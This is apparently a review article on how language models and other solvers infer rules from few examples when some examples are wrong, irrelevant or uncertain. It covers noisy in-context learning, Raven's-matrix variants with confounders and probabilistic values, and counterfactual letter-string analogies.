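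Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, work out when such an alternative should win. Take the true rule and a rival, and let μ be the number of clean examples on which they give different outputs. If someone changes k of those outputs to what the rival would give, then

```
errors of the true rule  = k
errors of the rival rule = μ − k
```

Here μ is the number of examples on which the correct rule and its rival disagree, and k is the number of examples changed to fit the rival. If a solver picks the rule with the fewest errors and has no other reason to prefer either one, the two rules tie when k reaches half of μ. In the paper's example, "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace" show that the rule is to take the first word. The rival rule, taking the second word, fails on both, so μ is 2. If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", each rule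 fits one example and the solver has to guess.

Li and colleagues' arithmetic problems are much harder to make ambiguous than this. Every sum involves a carry, so base 7 and base 10 give different answers on all ten examples, and a tie would take five wrong ones. With three wrong, base 7 still fits seven examples and base 10 fits three. The rule can still be found by counting how many examples each base fits, so when the wrong examples mislead a model, it isn't because they outnumber the correct ones.

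The kind of error also mattered a great deal for the conventional program-search software that Si and Zhang tested. On eight text-editing tasks they designed to be fragile, one deliberately chosen wrong output made the software return a wrong rule every time, while random typing errors did so in 10.3% of trials. Language models showed the same general pattern in a small check on 20 similar tasks.

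Language models can adopt a wrong rule even when correct examples far outnumber wrong ones. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation, such as addition, an unknown symbol stands for. In the other, it learns what invented words mean. One wrong example, which followed a different rule, lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples and one wrong one.

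On the arithmetic task, most of the answers that went from right to wrong matched what the rival operation would give (81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). Moving the wrong example to a different place in the prompt also changed how much harm it did, even though the rule doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

Jiao and colleagues also found traces of both rules in the models' middle layers, but a preference for one only in the last few layers. In the last layer they show, one wrong example lowered the probability of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the rival from 0 to 0.22. When some examples were wrong, switching off a few attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the text, improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms. For Qwen3-4B, the best improvement was about 2%.

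Models are also more likely to mistake base 10 for the correct rule because they are so familiar with it. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by swapping two digits or adding a constant to every result, and gave models only correct examples of the new rules. Many models still reverted to ordinary arithmetic, although Qwen2.5 72B generally did so less as the number of examples grew. A base-10 example in Li and colleagues' test therefore adds evidence for a rule that some models already favour.

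### When a warning gives the model an excuse

Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report were not caused by wrong examples. In one base-9 problem, all ten examples were correct sums, but GPT-4o compared the outputs with base-10 sums and concluded that each was 10 too high. The differences are 1, 10 or 11, depending on which columns carry, and the model's rule fits only four of the ten examples.

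A base-7 problem shows an even clearer failure to check. GPT-4o guessed base 8, calculated 116 for a sum whose given answer was 126, got two more sums wrong in the same way, and then wrote that the outputs matched.

On an Atbash problem, GPT-4o tried to explain the cipher as a fixed shift, found that the shifts differed, and suggested that some examples might be incorrect. It then settled on a shift of 21 places. Again, all ten examples are correct. The warning about errors may have hurt by giving the model a reason to keep a bad rule and treat the mismatches as errors in the data. A warning should help a solver that can tell a rule with one exception from a rule that fails on most examples, but GPT-4o didn't check its rule carefully enough to do that.

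### What does a consistency score of 70% mean?

Accuracy can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. To detect this, Li and colleagues compute the consistency score:

```
consistency = (solved both times + unsolved both times) / all problems
```

Their most striking case is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on 100 Atbash problems. It solved 65 without noise and 65 with one wrong example in ten, so noise appears to have done nothing. But the problems were not all the same ones:

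| | Solved with noise | Unsolved with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without noise | 50 | 15 |
| Unsolved without noise | 15 | 20 |

The consistency score is (50 + 20) / 100, or 70%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is unstable, and that noise makes it fail on some problems while "incorrect generalization" lets it solve others. The second claim is odd, since a problem counts as solved only if the rule gives the right output for ten new inputs.

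A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clean runs would agree. If R1 had a 65% chance of solving every problem, independently each time, two runs would agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35², which is 54.5%. If instead it always solved the same 65 problems, they would agree 100% of the time. The true figure lies somewhere between, because some problems are easier than others. A simple mixture reproduces the observed table exactly, even though noise has no effect in it at all:

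| Problems | Chance of solving each | Solved both times | Only without noise | Only with noise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 easy | 100% | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 medium | 50% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 hard | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Nobody knows whether R1 behaved like this, but the same 70% could come entirely from noise or entirely from the model's ordinary variation. Li and colleagues report no comparison of two clean runs, although they could have calculated one for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 because they ran their first experiment three times in each condition. Clean runs can disagree. In the repeated *PotARCin* tests, GPT-5.4 had the same outcome on only about 80% of tasks.

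The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. On the 250 list functions, R1 lost 25 problems under noise and gained 6, and its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4%. If noise made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 times. So noise almost certainly hurt R1 on list functions. R1's consistency score was lower on Atbash (70%) than on list functions (87.6%), even though there is no sign of net harm on Atbash, so the score alone would be a misleading measure of harm.

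### Sample-steered Rule Refinement

Li and colleagues also propose a remedy, Sample-steered Rule Refinement. It builds on the method of Qiu and colleagues but has the model look at parts of the evidence separately:

1. Split the ten examples into two halves. Ask the model for one rule from each half and one from all ten examples.
2. Run all three rules as programs on the ten examples and keep the one that gets the most right.
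3. If its score reaches a set threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, show the model the rule with some examples it gets right and some it gets wrong, and ask for a new rule.
5. Run the new rule, and replace the old one only if it gets more examples right. Repeat steps 3 to 5 up to three times.

Suppose the rule is to drop the first number, and the fourth of ten examples is wrong. The model may propose a convoluted rule for the first half, but "drop the first number" fits every example in the second half. That rule fits nine of the ten examples overall, so it will probably be chosen in step 2.

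With one wrong example, one half is always clean. With two, the chance that a random split puts both in the same half, leaving the other clean, is 4/9, or 44%. With three, the chance that all three are in the same half is 4/9 × 3/8, or 17%. Li and colleagues report results for the method only with one wrong example, where a clean half is guaranteed.

In that case the method did well. The table compares it with step-by-step reasoning and with majority voting over several such attempts:

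| Problems solved with 10% wrong examples (%) | Step by step | Voting | Best of the first three rules | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, base 8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 20.0 | 29.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o, list functions | 40.4 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, base 8 | 83.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | 26.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, list functions | 52.0 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 |

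The new method had the best score, sometimes tied, in 13 of 14 combinations of task and model. Li and colleagues report that its score dropped by an average of 2.1 points under noise, compared with 3.6 to 8.5 for the other methods. These averages count increases as drops. If increases offset drops instead, the new method's average drop is 0.7 points, so it was steadier than they report.

Most of the gain came from the first three rules, and revision added little except on GPT-4o's base-8 problems. The revision prompt's claim that the current rule "is not correct" is false if the model has already found the true rule and only the corrupted example doesn't fit it. Step 5 limits the effect of this error, since only a rule that fits all ten examples could replace a true rule that fits nine.

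It is unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the examples. The method can also run its candidate rules, which step-by-step reasoning and voting can't do, and GPT-4o's base-7 mistake shows how valuable that is. On list functions with GPT-4o, the method beat step-by-step reasoning by 13.2 points without noise and 16.8 points with it, so most of its advantage there has little to do with wrong examples. One could isolate the effect of splitting by asking the model for three rules based on all ten examples and choosing among them in the same way.

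Si and Zhang tested a related defence for their program-search software. The defence finds a rule for each of several separate groups of examples, then takes a vote among the groups. On generated tasks where one chosen error had misled the software, voting always recovered the right rule. On a public benchmark, the majority was often narrow even before an attack, and an attacker who knew the groups could reduce accuracy to zero. Both methods are weak when the groups are small, because five examples may not be enough to distinguish the true rule from the alternatives.

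### Does the number of wrong examples matter, or their proportion?

Eight or ten examples leave little room to vary the noise, so *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used 64, 256 or 1,024. It tested 15 models on 300 functions taken from programming exercises. It made between 1/64 and 3/4 of the examples wrong by replacing the correct output with the function's output for a different input. The models predicted the output for a new input directly and did not have to state a rule.

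The models handled wrong examples surprisingly well. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples were wrong, and it remained decent even when three quarters were. It depended mainly on the proportion of wrong examples rather than their number. With one in eight wrong, accuracy was similar whether the prompt had 64 examples (8 wrong) or 1,024 (128 wrong). The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, when given 1,024 examples.

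A model can still learn a rule when 48 of 64 examples are wrong, because the borrowed outputs in those 48 have no common pattern. The true rule fits the other 16, which is probably more than any other simple rule fits. If all 48 had followed one other rule, that rule would have been the better answer.

Yan and colleagues also varied the warning. One prompt didn't mention errors, another said that a small portion of the examples were incorrect, and a third gave the exact number. The differences were generally insignificant, whereas the warning had clearly helped GPT-4 in Qiu and colleagues' test. (When half or more of the examples were wrong, "a small portion" was itself misleading.)

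The finding about proportions probably doesn't extend down to a handful of examples. One wrong example in eight is the same proportion as 8 in 64, yet it lowered Claude 2's score by almost two thirds in the 2023 study. Seven correct examples may be barely enough to identify a rule, while 56 are more than enough. The two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring. Yan and colleagues gave credit for each correct output, while Qiu and colleagues gave credit only for a rule that was right on all eight new inputs.

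### Do reasoning models handle wrong examples better?

R1 was better than DeepSeek-V3 at finding rules in general, but it wasn't clearly better at ignoring errors, even though a reasoning model can test a rule on each example and set aside the one that doesn't fit. On list functions with one wrong example, R1 solved 68.4% of the problems, compared with 52.0% for DeepSeek-V3 reasoning step by step. Noise lowered R1's score by 7.6 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 6.4.

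Longer reasoning doesn't always help models find rules. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models often did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts at inferring hidden rules from a few examples. They attribute this to errors that build up when a model divides the problem badly, solves a part incorrectly or draws the wrong final conclusion. Yan and colleagues found that most models did worse on clean examples when the prompt required them to write an analysis before answering. In Li and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 0% to 77.5% on noisy base-7 problems but lowered GPT-4o's from 34.7% to 20.0% on noisy Atbash.

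These are mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, and there is little evidence about newer ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) shows that random irrelevant documents can sharply lower the accuracy of strong reasoning models, but ignoring irrelevant documents is a different problem from handling false examples. When all the examples were correct, GPT-5 inferred O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic in 73.3% of cases from eight examples and in 87.2% from 512, while GPT-4o-mini reached 40.3% and 47.2%. Adding a few ordinary sums to those examples would test whether GPT-5 can still infer an unfamiliar rule when some examples follow the familiar one.

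## What do irrelevant attributes and uncertain values do to Raven's matrices?

Irrelevant attributes and uncertain values make the rule in a puzzle harder to find but, unlike wrong examples, don't contradict it. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, added irrelevant attributes to Raven's matrices and replaced exact values with probabilities. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. At full strength, each change alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. Both together lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 81.0% to 17.0% and R1's from 82.8% to 23.2%. Guessing gets 12.5% on this test.

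The puzzles are a poor test of reasoning under uncertainty, because a solver can ignore the probabilities and still recover the original puzzle. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is a serious weakness of these models, which may still be true.

### Raven's matrices as lists of numbers

The puzzles build on I-RAVEN, a computer-generated set of Raven's matrices with eight candidate answers each. In the version used here, every panel contains one object, and numbers stand for its shape, size and colour. A panel might be (4, 5, 2). Giving a model these numbers instead of a picture tests its reasoning separately from its vision. Each attribute follows one of four rules:

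| Rule | Example (three rows of one attribute) |
|---|---|
| Constant: the value stays the same along the row | 5 5 5 / 3 3 3 / 1 1 1 |
| Progression: it rises or falls by 1 or 2 per panel | 2 3 4 / 5 6 7 / 1 2 3 |
| Arithmetic: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two (never used for shape) | 2 1 3 / 4 0 4 / 3 5 8 |
| Distribute three: every row has the same three values, shifted by one place | 3 6 4 / 4 3 6 / 6 4 3 |

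Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, made a harder version called I-RAVEN-X, with ten panels per row instead of three and up to 1,000 values per attribute instead of ten. In one row, the colour values are 611, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 551 and 0, and the tenth is missing. The first value is the sum of all the others, so the missing one is 58, but GPT-4 answered 352.

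The longer rows and larger numbers did little harm to the reasoning models. Between I-RAVEN and the largest I-RAVEN-X puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 81.0%, and R1's rose from 80.6% to 82.8%.

### One row through each change

The row below has three panels instead of ten to keep it short. The shape stays the same, the size goes up by one from each panel to the next, and the third panel's colour value is the sum of the first two.

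```
                     Panel 1              Panel 2               Panel 3
I-RAVEN              (4, 5, 2)            (4, 6, 1)             (4, 7, 3)
Up to 1,000 values   (412, 305, 640)      (412, 306, 121)       (412, 307, 761)
One confounder       (412, 305, 640, 58)  (412, 306, 121, 977)  (412, 307, 761, 214)

Panel 1 with uncertain values
  shape    411: 0.08    412: 0.79    413: 0.13
  size     304: 0.12    305: 0.71    306: 0.17
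  colour   639: 0.21    640: 0.53    641: 0.26
```

The numbers 58, 977 and 214 are values of a confounding attribute, for which the puzzle generator draws a new random number for every panel and every candidate answer. As with irrelevant sentences in word problems, nothing in the prompt marks these numbers as irrelevant, but a solver can infer that they are because the puzzle's rules almost never fit random numbers. If a row has ten random numbers below 1,000, the chance that the last equals the sum of the other nine is about one in 350 million, and the other rules are even less likely to fit.

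The probabilities imitate a vision system that isn't sure what it has seen. For each value, the generator picks the probability of the true number T at random between a lower limit p_L and 1, then divides the remainder between its two neighbours:

```
p(T)  is uniform between p_L and 1      (p_L = 0.70 or 0.51)
p(N1) is uniform between 0 and 1 − p(T)
p(N2) = 1 − p(T) − p(N1)
```

Since p_L is above 0.5, the true number is always the most probable of the three, and it is also always the middle one. A solver that keeps the middle number and deletes everything else recovers the clean puzzle without weighing the possibilities.

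Camposampiero and colleagues express the amount of irrelevant material as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, a logarithmic unit from engineering. There are three relevant attributes, so with n confounders the ratio is

```
SNR = 10 × log10(3 / n)

n = 1:    10 × log10(3)    =  4.77 dB
n = 3:    10 × log10(1)    =  0 dB
n = 10:   10 × log10(0.3)  = −5.23 dB
```

### What happened to o3-mini and R1

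Each model saw the whole matrix in one prompt and chose among the eight candidates. The results are for 500 puzzles with up to 1,000 values per attribute:

| Condition | SNR (dB) | o3-mini, solved (%) | R1, solved (%) | o3-mini, tokens | R1, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ∞ | 81.0 | 82.8 | 7,209 | 5,505 |
| 1 confounder | 4.77 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 11,521 | 8,919 |
| 3 confounders | 0 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 11,669 | 8,429 |
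| 5 confounders | −2.22 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 12,640 | 8,681 |
| 10 confounders | −5.23 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 13,709 | 8,912 |
| Uncertain values, p_L = 0.70 | ∞ | 75.0 | 67.4 | 13,112 | 6,995 |
| Uncertain values, p_L = 0.51 | ∞ | 75.6 | 63.0 | 13,028 | 7,518 |
| 10 confounders and p_L = 0.51 | −5.23 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 18,482 | 7,147 |

(R1's token count on clean puzzles is 5,505 in one of the paper's tables and 6,324 in another. The higher number is also the count for a smaller version of R1, so it is probably a copying error.)

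Adding one confounder lowered o3-mini's score by 5 points, and adding nine more lowered it by only another 6. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty. Part of the first drop might come from the prompts' wording, since the example prompts ask for the "correct" answer to a clean puzzle and the "best matching" answer to a noisy one. With 500 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, which is enough to explain why R1's scores rise and fall between one and ten confounders.

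Uncertain values harmed R1 much more than o3-mini. Lowering p_L from 0.70 to 0.51 made no real difference to o3-mini, as expected if it simply picks the most probable number.

If the two kinds of noise reduced accuracy independently, o3-mini would solve about 65% of the puzzles with both (81.0% × 69.8/81.0 × 75.6/81.0) and R1 about 59%. Both models scored more than 35 percentage points below these estimates.

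### Why arithmetic seems to survive

With both kinds of noise, o3-mini got 41.1% of the arithmetic attributes right, and R1 got 45.3%. Random guessing would probably do slightly better, so these scores are not good evidence of remaining skill.

This happens because of how the generator builds the candidate answers. In the example prompts in *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the benchmark, the eight candidates are all the combinations of two values for each of three attributes. In one puzzle, the shape is 3 or 7, the size is 1 or 2, and the colour is 5 or 7. A random pick gets each attribute right half the time, but all three right only one time in eight.

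This design fixes a flaw in RAVEN, the dataset that preceded I-RAVEN. In RAVEN, each wrong answer differed from the right one in a single attribute, so a solver could find the right answer without looking at the matrix by choosing the most common value of each attribute among the answer choices.

A 50% baseline also makes the models' arithmetic on clean puzzles less impressive. o3-mini got 60.8% of the arithmetic attributes right and R1 got 65.8%. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't find the sum, o3-mini worked out only about 22% of the attributes and R1 about 32%. Camposampiero and colleagues report arithmetic gains of up to 65.4 points for reasoning models over GPT-4 and Llama-3, but those older models had to produce the number themselves. Much of the gain may come from the reasoning models having only two values to choose from.

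The arithmetic scores can also show which rules the noise damaged. Size and colour each follow the arithmetic rule about a quarter of the time. If the generator chooses their rules independently, 9/16 of the puzzles have no arithmetic attribute, 3/8 have one and 1/16 have two. A model that gets a share a of the arithmetic attributes right, and never makes a mistake on the other rules, should then solve this share of the puzzles:

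```
9/16 + (3/8) × a + (1/16) × a²
```

| | Arithmetic attributes right (%) | Predicted puzzles solved (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, clean | 60.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| o3-mini, 10 confounders | 45.6 | 74.6 | 69.8 |
| o3-mini, uncertain values | 53.2 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| o3-mini, both | 41.1 | 72.7 | 17.0 |
| R1, clean | 65.8 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| R1, 10 confounders | 53.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, uncertain values | 46.4 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
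| R1, both | 45.3 | 74.5 | 23.2 |

On clean puzzles, the prediction is within a point of the actual score for both models, so nearly all of their errors seem to involve arithmetic. The prediction is off by no more than 5 points in most of the noisy conditions, but by more than 50 with both kinds of noise. Accuracy on arithmetic was already low, so the collapse must come from errors on the easy rules, such as a value that stays the same along the row. R1 had already started to make errors on these rules with uncertain values alone.

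### Why is the combination so damaging?

One possible explanation is that each kind of noise alone leaves the model an easy first step. With confounders and exact values, a constant attribute appears as the same number ten times in a row, and the model can ignore attributes that look random. With uncertain values and no confounders, the model has to decode only three attributes, all of them relevant. With both confounders and uncertain values, the model can't easily tell which attributes are regular before decoding them, and there are 377 values to decode (13 attributes in each of 29 panels).

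Models can probably pick out the most probable of the three numbers in an I-RAVEN-X value without much difficulty. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of outcomes with their frequencies and asked for the most common one. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were right at least 95% of the time, even with 54 possible outcomes. The harder part may be inferring that the other two numbers can be discarded, or doing this a few hundred times without losing track.

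The prompt also gets much longer. A clean puzzle contains 111 numbers, counting the candidate answers. Ten confounders raise this to 481, and probabilities alone raise it to 666. With both, the total is 2,886 if the confounders have probabilities too, or 1,036 if they don't. Neither paper includes an example of this prompt. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that longer, less efficient prompts may themselves impair the models' reasoning. They also call their three-number distributions an oversimplification, because a real vision system would spread its uncertainty over more values and make other kinds of error.

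Other research suggests that length alone wouldn't cause such a large drop. The longest version of the prompt is probably about 10,000 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of at least 7.9% from 30,000 extra tokens that the model could not attend to. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that hiding tokens in this way itself harms performance. When a small model had to look up a code in a long text, 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler did not reduce its accuracy. Statements that gave a different code for the same item eliminated most of its accuracy, while statements that merely had the same format had little effect. Confounders resemble the statements that only shared a format, because they look like real attributes but don't support a wrong answer. However, looking up one code is much easier than comparing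 hundreds of numbers, so length may matter more in a matrix.

A control could separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of uncertainty. Writing every value in the same format with probabilities of 0, 1 and 0 would keep the prompt just as long but remove the uncertainty. Neither paper reports such a test.

### Did the models run out of tokens?

Camposampiero and colleagues limited the models to 25,000 reasoning tokens by default. They counted a response with no answer as a choice of the first candidate, which is effectively a guess. With both kinds of noise, o3-mini used 18,482 tokens on average, so many of its attempts may have hit the limit. The papers don't report how many did.

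If the average token counts include the attempts that were cut short, at most 74% of o3-mini's attempts can have used 25,000 tokens, because a larger share would have made its average higher. If those attempts scored 12.5%, o3-mini solved at most about 30% of the puzzles it finished. For R1, the same calculation gives at most 29% of attempts at the limit and at most 27% of finished puzzles solved. Both models therefore did badly even when they had enough tokens.

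At high reasoning effort, o3-mini solved 31.0% of the puzzles with both kinds of noise, using an average of 53,596 tokens. Camposampiero and colleagues call this a marginal improvement over medium effort, although it nearly doubles the score. It is still less than half of o3-mini's score with either kind of noise alone. Extra effort did not help on the clean puzzles, where o3-mini scored 80.6% at high effort and 81.0% at medium.

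R1, by contrast, used fewer tokens with both kinds of noise (7,147) than with ten confounders alone (8,912), even though the puzzles were much harder. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) observed a similar drop in newer models. When they put passages from Shakespeare before a problem, the models reasoned for less time and checked their answers less often. On difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview also used fewer tokens, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6%. R1 may have stopped too early for a similar reason, but this can't explain the failure of o3-mini, which reasoned for longer as the noise increased.

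### How ARLC solves the same puzzles

Camposampiero and colleagues compare the language models with ARLC, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness, a small program they designed for Raven's matrices. It solved 82.9% of the puzzles with both kinds of noise, averaged over five training runs. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each value v into a vector z(v), a list of 1,024 numbers. An operation called binding combines z(2) and z(3) into z(5), so the program can add values by combining vectors. The reverse operation subtracts them.
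2. Represent an uncertain value as a weighted mixture, such as 0.12 × z(304) + 0.71 × z(305) + 0.17 × z(306). Calculations on the mixture then cover all three possibilities at once.
3. Apply five learned rules to the first two rows and compare each rule's prediction for the last panel with the real one. The closer the match, the more confidence the rule gets.
4. Apply all five rules to the third row, average their predictions according to confidence, and choose the most similar candidate.

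Every rule is a sum of some panels minus a sum of others, and training determines which panels go in each sum. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) used a template with 12 terms, with only 480 adjustable parameters in total. Hersche and colleagues extended the template to 22 terms for rows of ten panels.

When rows are short, two rules sometimes fit equally well. If the first two rows are 9, 0, 9 and 6, 3, 9, then adding the first two numbers gives the third in both. A rule for "distribute three" that assumes every row has the same total also fits, because both rows add up to 18. For a third row of 3, 2 and a gap, addition gives 5 and the other rule gives 13. The extra terms in the 12-term template let ARLC add a check on the columns that eliminates the wrong rule.

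To deal with confounders, the 2025 version gives more weight to attributes that clearly follow one rule. It measures this with entropy, which is low when one rule has nearly all the confidence and high when the confidence is evenly spread:

```
H = − Σ p(s) × log p(s)          (sum over the five rules)

score of a candidate = Σ (score for the attribute / H of the attribute)
                                 (sum over all attributes)
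```

Suppose one rule has a confidence of 0.96 for a real attribute and the other four have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.22, so the attribute gets a weight of 1/0.22, or about 4.5. For a confounder that fits all five rules equally badly, each rule has a confidence of 0.2, the entropy is 1.61, and the weight is about 0.6. Three real attributes have a total weight of 13.4, compared with 6.2 for ten confounders. With equal weights, the confounders would outweigh the real attributes by 10 to 3.

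In tests with 30 confounders and exact values, the weighting raised ARLC's average accuracy from 82.0% to 92.0%. Uncertain values were harder for it:

| ARLC, puzzles solved (%) | Average of five runs | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| 10 confounders | 92.6 | 98.8 |
| Uncertain values, p_L = 0.51 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Both | 82.9 | 88.0 |

Adding confounders to uncertain values lowered ARLC's average score by only one point, whereas it lowered o3-mini's by almost 59. The 88.0% in the abstract is ARLC's best score from five runs, but its average is still far above both language models' scores.

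### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing ARLC with the language models is not a fair test of general reasoning ability. ARLC learns the rules by training on matrices of this kind, and its template can express all four. It handles each attribute separately and receives the probabilities in a form designed for calculation. The language models got a long string of text, with no list of possible rules, no solved puzzles and no mention of irrelevant attributes.

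ARLC is also very specialised. On I-RAVEN puzzles with up to nine objects per panel, its average accuracy was only 80.0%, partly because its template can't express some of the rules about where the objects are. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can't transfer directly to other domains the way language models can.

ARLC's score still shows that most of the puzzles can be solved despite the noise, so the language models aren't failing because the questions are impossible.

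A fairer test would give the language models some of the same help, such as a list of the four rules or the ability to write and run code. Splitting up the puzzle would probably help too. When Hersche and colleagues gave GPT-4 a separate prompt for each attribute of the I-RAVEN puzzles, its accuracy on arithmetic attributes rose from 27.1% to 73.6%. Camposampiero and colleagues decided against separate prompts because these would have made the confounder experiments trivial. This suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in sorting through all the attributes at once.

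It is unclear how current models would do. o3-mini and R1 are nearly two years old, and a model that can run code could replace each noisy value with its middle number in a few lines of Python.

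## Do letter and digit analogies survive unfamiliar symbols and layouts?

Researchers can also make a puzzle unfamiliar without adding noise, for example by reordering the alphabet or moving the blank in a matrix. The rule still fits exactly, and every value is certain and relevant. GPT models from 2022 and 2023 often lost accuracy on such puzzles while people did not, though some changes had little effect on either. Researchers disagree about whether the models lost accuracy because they are weak at analogical reasoning or because they have difficulty counting.

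### GPT-3 against college students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) started the dispute by reporting that GPT-3 matched or beat the average UCLA student in most conditions across four kinds of analogy problem. On letter strings, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students. On digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices, its odds were 1.88 times those of 40 students when both had to write the answer themselves. If the students had solved 60% of the matrices, for example, that ratio would put GPT-3 at 74%. Students' scores varied widely, and the best student solved every matrix.

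GPT-3 and the students also tended to do poorly on the same types of letter-string problem, with a correlation of 0.70. Webb and colleagues had invented the digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix effects with an open-weights model, Mixtral-8x7B.

Letter-string puzzles are much older, and the ordinary alphabet is very common in training text. A model might therefore continue "i j k" with "l" out of habit, without a general idea of how to find the next item in a list. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed testing for this by changing a task's conditions so that the general procedure stays the same but the specific answers change. A solver with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions.

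### A problem in a reordered alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to three of the four kinds of problem. For the letter strings, they reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets of each kind. They also made alphabets of symbols such as * and @. Each problem uses one of six changes:

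| Change | Example in the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

One of their alphabets swaps *b* and *u*. Here is a successor problem in it:

```
Alphabet    aucdefghijklmnopqrstbvwxyz
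Example     e f g h → e f g i
Target      q r s t → ?
```

1. Compare the two example strings. Only the last letter changes, from *h* to *i*.
2. Find *h* in the given alphabet. The letter after it is *i*, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. Find *t* in the given alphabet. The letter after it is *b*.
4. The answer is *q r s b*.

A wrong answer can show how the solver reached it. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet would write *q r s u*, and someone who took the rule to be "replace the last letter with *i*" would write *q r s i*.

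Many problems in an alphabet like this one don't depend on the swap. If the target were *i j k l*, the answer would be *i j k m* in either alphabet. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), only 28 of 175 neighbouring pairs involve a moved letter when two letters change places, compared with 164 of 175 when 20 do. The heavily reordered alphabets are therefore a much stricter test.

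### How people and GPT models did on letter strings

Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and had each solve 14 problems. They also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all at temperature 0. They tried three prompts on the models and reported results for the one that worked best.

Some problems added up to three complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed target. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *l k j i* become? The table averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

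| Correct answers (%) | Simple | One complication | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| Number of answers from people | 1,876 | 1,062 | 504 | 504 |
| Number of answers from each model | 2,140 | 2,560 (GPT-3: 2,100) | 2,450 | 2,450 |

On the simple problems, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet changed and did especially badly with symbols. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate as more letters changed places.

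Even in the ordinary alphabet, the models scored about 60%, somewhat below adults, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026). Lewis and Mitchell got GPT-3 results close to those of Webb and colleagues, but their human participants did better on the simple problems than Webb's UCLA students. GPT-3's original advantage on letter strings therefore depended partly on which people it was compared with.

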